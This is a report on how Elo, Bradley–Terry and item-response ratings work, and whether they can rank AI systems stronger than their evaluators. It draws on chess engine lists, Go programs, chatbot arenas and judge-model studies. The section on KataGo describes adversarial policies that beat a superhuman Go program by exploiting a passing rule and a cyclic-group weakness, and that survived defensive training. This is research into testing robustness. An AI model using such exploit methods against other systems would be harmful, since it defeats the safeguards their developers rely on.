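# Can Comparative Ratings Measure Ability Beyond the Evaluator's Own?

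## What a rating measures and who decides the result

A comparative rating is a number that summarizes a competitor's results against others. The best known is the Elo rating, which converts wins and losses into positions on a scale where a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. Examiners use a related method, item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from right and wrong answers. In this report, "candidate" means the person, program or AI system being rated.

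Either method can rate a candidate above everyone who helped build the scale. This happened long ago in chess. The last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005, when the former world champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. Programs are still rated, and Stockfish, the strongest that runs on ordinary processors, was at about 3650 in November 2026 on a scale based on games between programs. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, was at 2804 on the human list in December.

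A chatbot's rating can look the same, four digits with a margin of error, but come from the votes of people who read two answers to one prompt and pick the one they prefer. If the chatbot knows more than the voters, it is not obvious what the rating measures.

### Three sources of results

The arithmetic behind the two ratings is nearly identical. What differs is how a win comes to count as a win.

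In chess, the rules decide the result. Checkmate is a contest outcome, a result that follows from the task itself and needs nobody's opinion. CCRL, a volunteer group that plays chess programs against one another, works entirely from such results. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, which Banks (2026) posted for the group, Stockfish 18's rating at one form of chess is based on 5,897 games, and no one had to judge whether any of the moves were good. The same approach works for AI models if their products can compete. *ArtifactArena* (2026) pits artifacts built by AI models against each other in games, from both starting sides, and counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

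Exams use a key, so the result depends on ground truth, the correct answer known independently of whoever does the marking. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) uses five question sets of this kind. For most of them, a simple match between the candidate's final answer and the key is enough. For two sets with free-form answers, one of short factual questions and one of school mathematics, a language model does the matching. This brings back a little opinion, but not much, because the model is given the correct answer and only has to check whether the candidate's answer agrees with it.

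The remaining source is the verdict, a result based on a judge's opinion of which of two performances is better or whether an answer is right. The judge can be a person or a model. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for chatbots as an "A vs B" comparison, which feeds people's subjective preferences into a system that Elo designed for chess players. Verdicts are attractive when there is no answer key. *SciArena* (2025) ranks models on tasks grounded in the scientific literature, whose answers nobody can simply look up, by fitting votes to the same statistical model that others fit to game results.

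The same answers can be ranked by ground truth or by a judge's verdicts. Remeli and Hardt collected answers from between 10 and 27 models, depending on the question set, and marked them against an answer key. They then showed pairs of the same answers to a judge model, without the key, and asked which answer it was more confident was correct. Comparing the two resulting rankings of the models shows directly how far the judge can be trusted. This comparison is only possible where a key exists, which is where verdicts are least needed.

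### The formula behind the numbers

Most of these ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one candidate beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the Elo scale, with R_A and R_B for the two ratings, it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1, the power of ten is 0.1, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A draw usually counts as half a win.

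| A's lead in rating points | Expected odds for A | Expected share of wins for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The formula has several parents:

- Louis Thurstone, a psychologist, proposed in 1927 that a person who compares two things has a noisy impression of each and picks whichever impression is stronger.
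- Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, arrived at the model at the end of the 1920s while working out how to score chess tournaments.
- Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952 and gave it its name.
- Arpad Elo popularised a closely related method for chess, which he set out in a book in 1978.

Thurstone's own version assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, while Bradley and Terry's uses a logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two usually give very similar fits. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the common reasons for preferring the logistic form: it is easier to compute, and its heavier tails, which leave more room for upsets between opponents of very different strength, fit real data better.

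In this model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, the model puts A over C at 100 to 1, even if A and C have never met. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this property in 1955. Multiplying odds lets a scale extend past the strongest opponent that any weak player could usefully face. But it is also an assumption about the candidates, and results can contradict it. For example, A may have a style that troubles B but not C.

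### A question in the place of an opponent

The simplest model in item response theory carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Write a for the candidate's ability and d for the difficulty of a question:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent. Using e instead of 10 and 400 changes only the units, so one Rasch unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A candidate has one chance in eleven of correctly answering a question 400 points above their ability, the same as their chance of beating a player 400 points stronger.

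Hamilton and colleagues point out that playing someone amounts to taking a test whose difficulty equals that person's strength. Conversely, *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) treats the Rasch model as a Bradley–Terry model with two separate groups, students and questions, in which every comparison pairs a student with a question. Students are never compared directly with each other, but they end up on one scale because they have answered the same questions.

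There is a second derivation, due to the psychometrician David Andrich, that explains more about what a comparison of two answers can reveal. Give one question of difficulty d to two candidates with abilities a and b. Suppose that, given those abilities and that difficulty, one candidate's success has no bearing on the other's. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is

e^(a − d) / [(1 + e^(a − d)) (1 + e^(b − d))]

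and the chance of the reverse is the same fraction with e^(b − d) on top. Divide the first by the second and everything cancels except e^(a − b). The difficulty has dropped out. Among discriminative pairs, where exactly one of the two answers is correct, the odds depend only on the gap between the candidates, which is Bradley–Terry again.

Difficulty still affects how often such a pair turns up. If two candidates are one Rasch unit apart, exactly one of them will be right half the time on a question pitched at the weaker one's level. On a question five units easier, this happens in fewer than 1 case in 100, because both nearly always succeed. At either difficulty, the stronger candidate is the one who is right in 73% of the discriminative pairs. Easy questions are therefore not misleading, but a tester would need more than fifty times as many of them to learn as much about which candidate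 is stronger.

### Order, distance and level

A rating can support claims of different strengths. The weakest is about order, that A is stronger than B. A claim about distance adds how much stronger A is, which in this model means the odds that A beats B. A claim about level is about how good A is in absolute terms, such as the share of a syllabus A has mastered or how often A's moves are the best available.

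Results between candidates determine only the differences between their ratings. The formula uses only R_B − R_A, so adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves every prediction unchanged. *ArtifactArena* sets the average of its ratings at exactly 1000, while Boubdir and colleagues start every model in their simulations at 1400, and neither figure has any meaning on its own. Ten beginners and ten grandmasters could produce identical tables if each group played only among themselves. For the same reason, subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from Stockfish's 3650 doesn't give the odds of a game between them, because the two ratings come from separate pools of games. Putting both pools on one scale requires an anchor, which is a candidate, question or group whose value is fixed so that the other numbers have a reference point.

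Ratings on different CCRL lists can't be compared directly, because each list has its own pool of opponents and its own zero point. Banks gives ratings for two chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares, Fischer random chess and Chess324. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points at the first and 3829 at the second, but this doesn't mean the program is 264 points worse at Chess324.

The gaps between programs' ratings carry over better from one list to the other, though unevenly. Dragon 3.3 trails Stockfish by 95 points on both lists, but Halogen 16 trails it by 198 on one and 121 on the other. The order of the programs is broadly the same on both lists, except where their ratings are close. Reckless 0.9.0 is 8 points ahead of Stockfish at Fischer random chess and 7 behind it at Chess324. Each of these ratings has a margin of error of 5 to 9 points, so the games don't settle which program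 is stronger.

Another weakness of distance is that it depends on the contest as much as on the candidates. Hamilton and colleagues describe a shoot-out in which two sides each attempt the same task round after round, and the first to lead by a set number of successes wins. Suppose the better side is rated 100 points higher and wins 64% of the time when a lead of one is enough. If the contest requires a lead of three, the gap between the same two sides becomes 300 points and the better side wins 85% of the time. The gap grows in proportion to the required lead because the longer contest leaves less to luck, even though neither side has improved. The order of the two sides stays the same, which is one reason to trust order more than distance.

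With verdicts, too, it is easier to support a claim about the candidates' order than about their accuracy. Remeli and Hardt found that ratings from their judge's verdicts closely tracked the candidates' true accuracy but did not recover the accuracy figures. Someone with only the verdicts could learn that one model answers more questions correctly than another without knowing whether it gets 40% or 90% of them right.

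### Doing and recognising

"Beyond the evaluator's own ability" can mean two things. A candidate may do something the evaluator cannot, such as play the winning move, find the proof or write the program. Or its performance may be better than another's without the evaluator being able to tell, even when shown both.

Evaluators can often recognise success that they could not achieve themselves. A tournament arbiter who would lose to every player in the hall can still confirm a checkmate, and a clerk with the answer key can mark an examination in a subject they never studied. In both cases the candidate can be far more able than the evaluator, because recognising success takes only the rules or the key, though producing a correct key is a separate problem. When the result is a judge's verdict, no rules or key can settle it. The ratings then depend on the judge's own ability to recognise success,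 and any mistakes the judge makes are recorded as wins and losses like any others.

Chess shows the difference between ratings based on contest outcomes and ratings based on verdicts. When two strong programs play a thousand games to the end, a novice can count the results. If every game instead stops at move 20 and the novice judges which side has the better position, the programs are just as strong, but their ranking now depends on how well the novice makes that judgment.

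Recognizing the better of two answers can demand less of a judge than marking a single answer right or wrong, which requires some standard of correctness. In a comparison, the judge only has to favor the better answer somewhat more often than the worse one, because many slight preferences can add up to a clear ranking. Remeli and Hardt tested both methods on a set of short factual questions, using the same fairly weak judge model and no answer key. The ranking from paired comparisons was much closer to the true ranking than the one from marks on single answers.

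## Ratings from games that need no judge

When the rules of a game decide who won, a program can be rated above every human without a stronger judge. It only has to play opponents near its own level, because the rating formula adds up the gaps in strength between players. These ratings can mislead because they depend on who has played whom and assume that strength against one opponent carries over to the next.

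### Correcting a rating after each game

Elo's method corrects the ratings game by game. Before a game, the formula gives A an expected score E_A between 0 and 1. Afterwards A has an actual score S_A, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The new rating is

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

and B's rating usually moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K, known as the K-factor, limits how far one game can move a rating. Boubdir and colleagues give the usual chess values as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. With K at 16, a player rated 1600 who beats one rated 1800 gains 12 points, because the formula expected a score of only 0.24. A loss would have cost 4 points.

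An underrated player scores better than expected, so their rating rises until their expected score matches their results. A larger K gets the rating there faster but also makes it move more after each lucky win.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for people, who improve and decline, but for a program that never changes, it only makes the rating depend on the order of the games. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 results between two models and reshuffled the same results many times. The ratings were stable when the better model won 60% of the games. When win rates were near 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering could leave the weaker model ahead. The average ratings stabilized once they covered about 100 orderings.

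### Fitting all the results at once

The alternative is to take all the results together and find the ratings that make them most probable, which statisticians call a maximum-likelihood fit. Suppose A has beaten B in w of n games, and the formula gives A a chance p of winning each one. This pair contributes

w log p + (n − w) log(1 − p)

and a computer adjusts the ratings until the sum over all pairs is as large as possible. At that point every candidate's expected total, added up over all its games, equals the total it actually scored. The order of the games no longer matters. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, define the Elo score of players with constant strength by a fit of this kind.

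Suppose candidate A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. A 75% score corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, which is about 191 points. A is therefore rated about 382 points above C, and the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A against C, even if the two have never played each other.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated a chain with these win rates using the game-by-game update. With K at 16, A finished an average of 376 points above C over 100 orderings, close to the theoretical figure, while a single ordering gave a gap of 483. With K at 1, the average gap was only 267 because the rating changes were too small for the ratings to spread out fully.

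If A and C do meet, their games test the model. Suppose A wins only 75% of them instead of 90%, and all three pairs play equally often. No set of three ratings can match those results. The best fit shrinks the A–B and B–C gaps to about 131 points each. It predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 68% and A beats C 82%, but the true figure is 75% for each pair.

If each program in a ladder scores 75% against the one below it, ten links span about 1,900 rating points, which corresponds to odds of 59,000 to 1. Nobody could measure such odds directly, since the weaker side would almost never win a game. With 1,000 games per link and no draws, the standard error is about 13 points for one link and about 40 for the whole ladder, because random errors partly cancel. Biases in the same direction add up, so if each link overstates the true gap by 20 points, perhaps because neighboring programs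 share a weakness that the newer one exploits, the top program is rated 200 points too high.

### Undefeated candidates and separate pools

The fit produces finite ratings with definite gaps only if, however the candidates are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win or draw against the other. One way to check this is to draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every game, and an arrow each way for a draw. The condition holds if a path along the arrows leads from every candidate to every other.

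Suppose players in the first group have won every game against players in the second. Adding 100 points to every rating in the first group leaves the predictions within each group unchanged and makes the observed results between the groups more probable. Adding another 100 makes them more probable still, so no finite gap fits the results best. If the two groups have never played each other, every gap fits equally well, as it did for the beginners and grandmasters who played only among themselves.

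An undefeated candidate is a group of one. Suppose that A has won all ten of its games against B:

| A's assumed lead over B, in points | Chance of ten wins in ten games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 6% |
| 400 | 39% |
| 800 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 99% |

When one player wins every game, a larger rating lead always fits the results better, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. Bertrand and colleagues find the same problem in the algebra, where a win rate of 0 or 1 implies an infinite difference in strength.

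Ten straight wins do support a lower limit on the lead. A lead below about 183 points would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A hundred straight wins raise that limit to about 607 points. To get a single number, a rater can add one imaginary draw to the record, which puts the lead at 529 points after ten wins and 921 after a hundred. These figures are finite, but they depend heavily on the imaginary draw. The game-by-game update hides the problem because it always returns a finite number, but an undefeated candidate's rating then depends more on K and the number of games than on strength.

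The practical solution is to find an opponent that can score some points against the candidate. If the candidate is far stronger than any human, that opponent has to be another program, often an earlier version of the candidate.

### Programs above every human

Stefan Pohl tests chess programs on two identical notebook computers and publishes a rating list that shows the method in its simplest form. Each new version plays 3,000 games over five days against the latest official release of Stockfish. In the list Pohl (2026) published on November 11, Stockfish 19 has a rating of 3905, which he set himself. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings no longer exist at this level.

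Stockfish 16, from June 2023, scored 36.9% against Stockfish 19, which gives it a rating of 3811. A development version from October 2026 scored 51.3%, for a rating of 3914. The two never played each other in the test, but both played Stockfish 19, and the 103-point gap between their ratings predicts that the newer program would score 64% against the older one. Pohl's margin of error for each rating is about 8 points, so the gap is real, even though no human could reliably tell from the moves which one was playing.

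A larger pool needs longer chains of opponents. In Banks's list for Fischer random chess, Stockfish 18 is 425 points above Leorik 3.2.1, the last of the 55 programs shown. But Stockfish's opponents averaged only 45 points below it, and Leorik's averaged only 60 points above it, so most of the evidence about the gap comes from games involving programs in the middle of the list.

In DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, the program had a rating of 5185. AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had already beaten the best professionals, was rated 4858, and the version that defeated Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3739. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87% that a 327-point lead predicts. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, had already beaten the Lee Sedol version 100 to 0. That score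 alone implies a lead of at least 600 points or so, but not how much more. The published gap of 1,446 points between the final AlphaGo Zero and the Lee Sedol version depends on games involving programs rated between them.

A match against a human gives a much rougher estimate. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) relays the result of a match between the program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game in which each side's pieces are hidden from the other. The program won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Counting draws as half, it scored 85%, which implies a lead of about 300 rating points, but with only twenty games the uncertainty is well over 100 points either way. More games would narrow this. But if programs keep improving, the human will soon score too little for any practical number of games to measure the gap, and later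 versions will have to play each other instead.

General-purpose AI models can play in the same way. Game Arena, a public platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, opened in August 2025 with chess. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every model would play every other more than a hundred times. The organizers later reported 40 or more matches per pairing, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). Because every pair meets, the ranking doesn't have to rely on long chains of comparisons. The models received the position as text and had no tools or help checking that a move was legal. OpenAI's o3 came first, with an estimated human rating of 1686, and xAI's Grok was second at 1395. For comparison, a program needs an estimated 3000 to enter the Top Chess Engine Championship.

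So the models on the first list were ordinary club players at best, but the same method would work if they became the strongest players in the world. Games become harder as the opponents improve, whereas the difficulty of a fixed set of questions stays the same. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings by February 2026. The platform was then adding poker and Werewolf.

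The new games are less clear examples of results that need no opinion. Luck in poker shrinks the measured gaps between players, so ranking them takes more hands. In Werewolf, a group of villagers talk among themselves to identify the hidden werewolves in the group. The rules determine who wins, and nobody grades the arguments. But a werewolf survives by convincing the other players, so its score partly reflects how gullible those particular models are and could fall against more careful opponents.

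Werewolf also has more than two players, which the Elo formula doesn't cover. Game Arena publishes an "equilibrium rating" for it. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation* (2025) develops a framework with the same name for evaluations with three or more sides, such as two models and the prompt they answer. The framework treats the evaluation as a game and looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no side can gain by changing its strategy alone. With more than two sides, finding an equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation. There may also be several equilibria with no obvious reason to prefer one, just as drivers could all keep to the left or all keep to the right.

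### Games that end in draws

Two competent tic-tac-toe players draw every game, so playing more games will never show which of them understands it better. Strong chess programs are also getting closer to drawing every game against each other. This loss of information when candidates are too strong for the task is called a ceiling effect, and here it comes from the game itself rather than from anyone's ability to judge it.

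A simple argument gives an upper limit on chess ratings. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of notes from a seminar on chess statistics, defines a strategy as "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half the games and losing the rest. A 25% score corresponds to a deficit of 191 points, so even a perfect player can rate no more than about 200 points above a top-class one. According to the notes, the best programs are plausibly already top-class at slow time limits, provided that they vary their moves a little. On that assumption, perfect play would rate no higher than the 3800s, and the notes give 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range. That range doesn't apply to Pohl's list or to CCRL's.

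Draws make games uninformative well before programs play perfectly. Suppose the better of two programs wins 2% of the games, loses 0.5% and draws the other 97.5%. It scores 50.75%, a lead of only 5 rating points. Only one game in forty has a winner, so a tester would need more than 400 games to be reasonably sure which program is better.

Testers have responded by changing the starting positions. Pohl uses openings that give White an advantage, and the programs play each opening twice, swapping sides. The pair of games ends level if the advantage is too small, because both are drawn, or too large, because White wins both. Between these extremes, the better program can win with White and still draw with Black. In the 27,000 games behind Pohl's list, White won 36.4%, Black won 0.1% (40 games) and 63.4% were draws. Almost all the list's information about the programs therefore comes from whether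 White won or drew.

Another response is to leave the draws out. One participant in the chess programmers' discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls this a "WILO" rating, for wins and losses, and recommends it because the gaps don't shrink as the programs get more computing time. In the example above, with 2% wins and 0.5% losses, the lead rises from 5 points to 241. An actual list in the same discussion shows Stockfish 13 with 1,157 wins and 46 losses, or 96% without draws. The participant adds that when games start from openings near the line between a win and a draw, the gaps in ordinary ratings are about half as large as the WILO gaps.

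Neither response needs a judge, and both can again rank programs that ordinary chess no longer separates. The size of the rating gap still depends on the contest, as it did in the shoot-out. The same two programs are 5 points apart with draws counted and 241 without them. Unbalanced openings also shift the contest toward attacking and defending slightly unusual positions, and the program that is best at this may not be the best from the normal starting position.

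### Strength that depends on the opponent

Giving a player a single rating assumes that one number describes their strength against every opponent. Chess programs did not fit this assumption well even when humans could still compete with them. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, describes two tournaments in Argentina in which the program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10. The opponents in one were on average 120 points stronger than in the other, so the same score gave Shredder a performance rating of 2740 against the stronger field and 2620 against the weaker one. Ten games are too few to prove much, but Sonas also saw a wider pattern. The strongest programs did worse than expected against humans rated more than 100 points below them and better than expected against humans above 2600, so a program's rating depended on which humans it played.

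Cycles are a more serious problem. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. Suppose three candidates form such a cycle, each winning 75% of its games against the next. All three then have the same total score, so the fit gives them the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for every game, when the actual chance is always 75% for one side.

Adding a copy of a player makes the predictions worse. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes this weakness for agents that perform similarly. If scissors is entered twice in the example and all pairs play equally often, rock has two opponents it usually beats and paper has two it usually loses to. The fit now puts rock about 88 points above paper, even though no player has changed how it plays. It predicts that rock will win 62% of their games, but paper actually wins 75%. This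 matters to AI developers because a company that enters several similar models changes the ratings of other companies' models.

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two remedies in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). The first, multidimensional Elo, gives each candidate its usual rating r and at least one further pair of numbers, u and v. The difference r_A − r_B in the formula becomes

r_A − r_B + u_A v_B − v_A u_B

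The added part must change sign when A and B swap places, but it doesn't have to rank the candidates in a single order, so it can represent a cycle. Balduzzi's group illustrated the method on versions of AlphaGo from its training.

Their second remedy, Nash averaging, handles copies of a candidate. Two players in an imagined game each pick a candidate and receive the result of the match between them. The best strategy is to pick at random among the candidates in certain proportions, and each candidate's score is its average result against that mixture. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the mixture is one third of each. If a second scissors enters, the two copies split the scissors' third, and no score changes. The drawback is that all the candidates in a cycle get equal scores, which may be correct but doesn't identify a winner.

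Even without cycles, Elo can rank a player below someone they beat more often than not. Bertrand and colleagues construct cases with three players in which A beats both B and C narrowly, perhaps 55% of the time, and B beats C by a wide margin, perhaps 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, A scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points per round and B scores 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. The Elo fit has to match these totals, so it ranks B above A. One could defend this ranking because B does score more in this pool, but it doesn't show who beats whom, which is what many readers expect from a rating.

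Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player a strength and a consistency, where a consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. In the example, the first player would be strong but inconsistent. This "disc" model keeps only the u and v part of the formula above. It always describes either a complete order or a complete cycle, and they prove that any table of win rates is a sum of such parts, at most one of which is an order. On artificial data from a pure cycle, Elo's predictions missed the true win rates by about 28 percentage points, while the disc model's were almost exactly right. The two did equally well where Elo's assumptions held.

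How much this matters depends on the game. The same researchers applied their model to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. When they kept only the pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main part of the data was a clean order. The StarCraft data never became as orderly, even with a threshold of 200 meetings. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites earlier studies that found violations of a consistent order in human chess and among Go programs. The two findings are compatible, because a dominant order can coexist with smaller cycles. One number per player seems good enough for rating chess players most of the time.

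Wojciech Czarnecki and others argued in 2020 that cycles fade as players improve in games like Go, where beginners have many ways to play badly and experts converge on similar good moves. If they are right, ratings should be most trustworthy at the top of the list. The most thorough test of this idea came from an attack on a superhuman Go program.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat KataGo. These adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against themselves, as in ordinary self-play. They could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights.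 Training started against weak early versions and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, which means without looking ahead. The adversary lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. A player could reasonably call this a technicality. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass in such positions, and the first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary.

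The second adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large circular group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and sometimes detected the danger only one move before the capture. More search reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In the table, a "visit" is roughly one position that KataGo examines before choosing a move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

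| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | cyclic | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | 1 million | cyclic | 50 | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | cyclic | 50 | 72% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 32 | cyclic | 50 | 0% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 4,096 | cyclic, retrained | 400 | 47% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 100,000 | cyclic, retrained | 40 | 17.5% |
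| December 2023, after more of the same | 512 | new, non-cyclic | not given | 91% |

Both of the 2022 adversaries lose to human amateurs. So KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversaries, which beat KataGo. This cycle includes players at the top of the game, where by Czarnecki's argument there should be few cycles.

The middle rows of the table show the first attempt at a defense. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it began winning again with a modified version of the attack. Progress now took more compute, however, and they think much more defensive training could plausibly make the attack impractical.

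The last row comes from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), which tested networks with more than twice as much of this training. A new adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo repeatedly gives it two stones. This attack holds up less well against deep search than the cyclic one, but it suggests that the developers had fixed one weakness without making the program robust in general.

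The adversary had access to KataGo's network, and KataGo, as a fixed program, couldn't learn from its defeats as a person would. One might object to the contest on both grounds, but the access turned out not to be essential. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that the authors didn't run. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The attack also worked, though far less often, on programs the adversary had never trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

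The adversary's rating depends on which opponents are counted. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, would by itself put it more than 600 points above KataGo, while its games against amateurs alone would rate it as a weak amateur. Combining both sets of games doesn't produce an accurate rating either. Suppose many other games have fixed KataGo's rating at 2,000 points above a certain amateur's, and the adversary plays equal numbers of games against each, winning 97.3% against KataGo and 10% against the amateur. The fitted rating would be about 440 points below KataGo's, which wrongly implies that the adversary would win only 7% of its games against KataGo and nearly all of its games against the amateur.

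KataGo's own high rating was not a mistake in the same sense, because it summarized real victories and predicted further ones against similar opponents. It did not measure the worst case, which is KataGo's result against the opponent best able to beat it. People had used and studied the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses. Adding more professionals and ordinary programs to the pool would have made the rating more precise, but it still would not have measured the worst case.

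The chess ceiling of 200 points above the best program holds only if that program scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. In Go, a superhuman program with 4,096 visits scored less than 3% against a program that amateurs can beat. The University at Buffalo notes partly account for this danger by having the chess program vary its moves so that an opponent can't prepare for its errors. Games between ordinary chess programs can't show whether that would be enough against an adversary trained to exploit those errors.

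## Tests that reach above the people who write them

Unlike a game against improving opponents, an exam gets harder only if somebody writes harder questions, and the writers may not know the answers. Examiners can use item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty from the results, so they don't have to judge it themselves. They still need questions that the best candidates sometimes get wrong, and a way to mark the answers.

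### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Suppose A gets 50% of the questions right on an easy test and B gets 88%. On a hard test, B gets 50% and C gets 88%. A score of 88% means the odds of a correct answer are about e² to 1, so in the Rasch model B is 2 units above A, and C is 2 units above B. The hard test is 2 units harder than the easy one, since B's score fell from 88% to 50%. The model predicts that C would get 98% on the easy test, which C has never taken.

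With many candidates and questions, a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. It starts from rough guesses and adjusts them until the observed table of right and wrong answers is as probable as possible, just as the Elo fit does with wins and losses. Examiners can be wrong about which questions are hard without distorting anyone's rating. But as in games, the method needs overlap, which here means shared candidates or shared questions.

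Questions also differ in how sharply they separate candidates. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a slope as well as a difficulty. Psychometricians usually write θ for ability, which leaves the letter a for the slope:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A slope of 1 gives the Rasch model, in which a candidate one unit above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time. A slope of 2 raises that to 88%, and a slope of 0.5 lowers it to 62%. A low slope often means that luck, or an unrelated skill such as understanding confusing wording, strongly affects who gets the question right.

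### Running out of hard questions

An answer that anyone could have predicted reveals little about the candidate. The two-parameter model makes this precise with a quantity called item information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The information a question provides, P(1 − P), is largest, at 0.25, when the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly, and it falls toward zero as success or failure becomes certain. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions.

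Suppose a test has 100 questions, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1. For a candidate with ability 0, each question contributes 0.25 to the Fisher information, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2, or about 35 Elo points. A candidate with ability 5 gets 99.3% of the questions right, so each question contributes less than 0.007 and the standard error is 1.2, or more than 200 Elo points.

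| Ability | Expected score | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error if half the questions have difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | practically none | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.47 | 0.8% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.2 | 51% | 0.28 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 3.3 | 91% | 0.43 |

A perfect score, like an undefeated record, gives no finite estimate of ability, only a lower limit. Here the limit is about 3.5, because a candidate with less ability would get all 100 questions right less than 5% of the time. The test can hardly rank candidates above that level. If two candidates have abilities of 5 and 7 and only one of them gets a question right, it is the stronger one 88% of the time, but on average this happens less than once in the whole test.

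The last column of the table shows that replacing half the questions with much harder ones makes the test far more precise at the top and somewhat less precise at ability 0. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same trade-off for AI tests, where questions of equal difficulty measure well in a narrow range, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with more noise. A steep slope also narrows the range in which a question is informative. A question with slope 2 is four times as informative as one with slope 1 for candidates at its own level, but only about a fifth as informative for candidates three units above it.

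Adaptive exams, such as the one many business schools use for admissions, avoid much of the loss by choosing each question according to the candidate's answers so far. A strong candidate soon sees only hard questions. But the computer can only choose from questions that somebody has already written.

### Questions the examiner cannot answer

An examiner who starts from the answer can set a question they could never solve. For example, they can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 and ask the candidate for the factors of 2,021,027. With primes of several hundred digits, a laptop can still do the multiplication instantly, but recovering the factors is so much harder that much internet encryption has relied on the difference. An examiner can also plant a fault in a working program and ask the candidate to find it.

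Test writers can easily make the questions harder by adding digits or hiding the fault better. The meaning of the score is less clear, because a candidate who learns one better factoring algorithm could go from solving almost none of the questions to almost all of them without improving at anything else.

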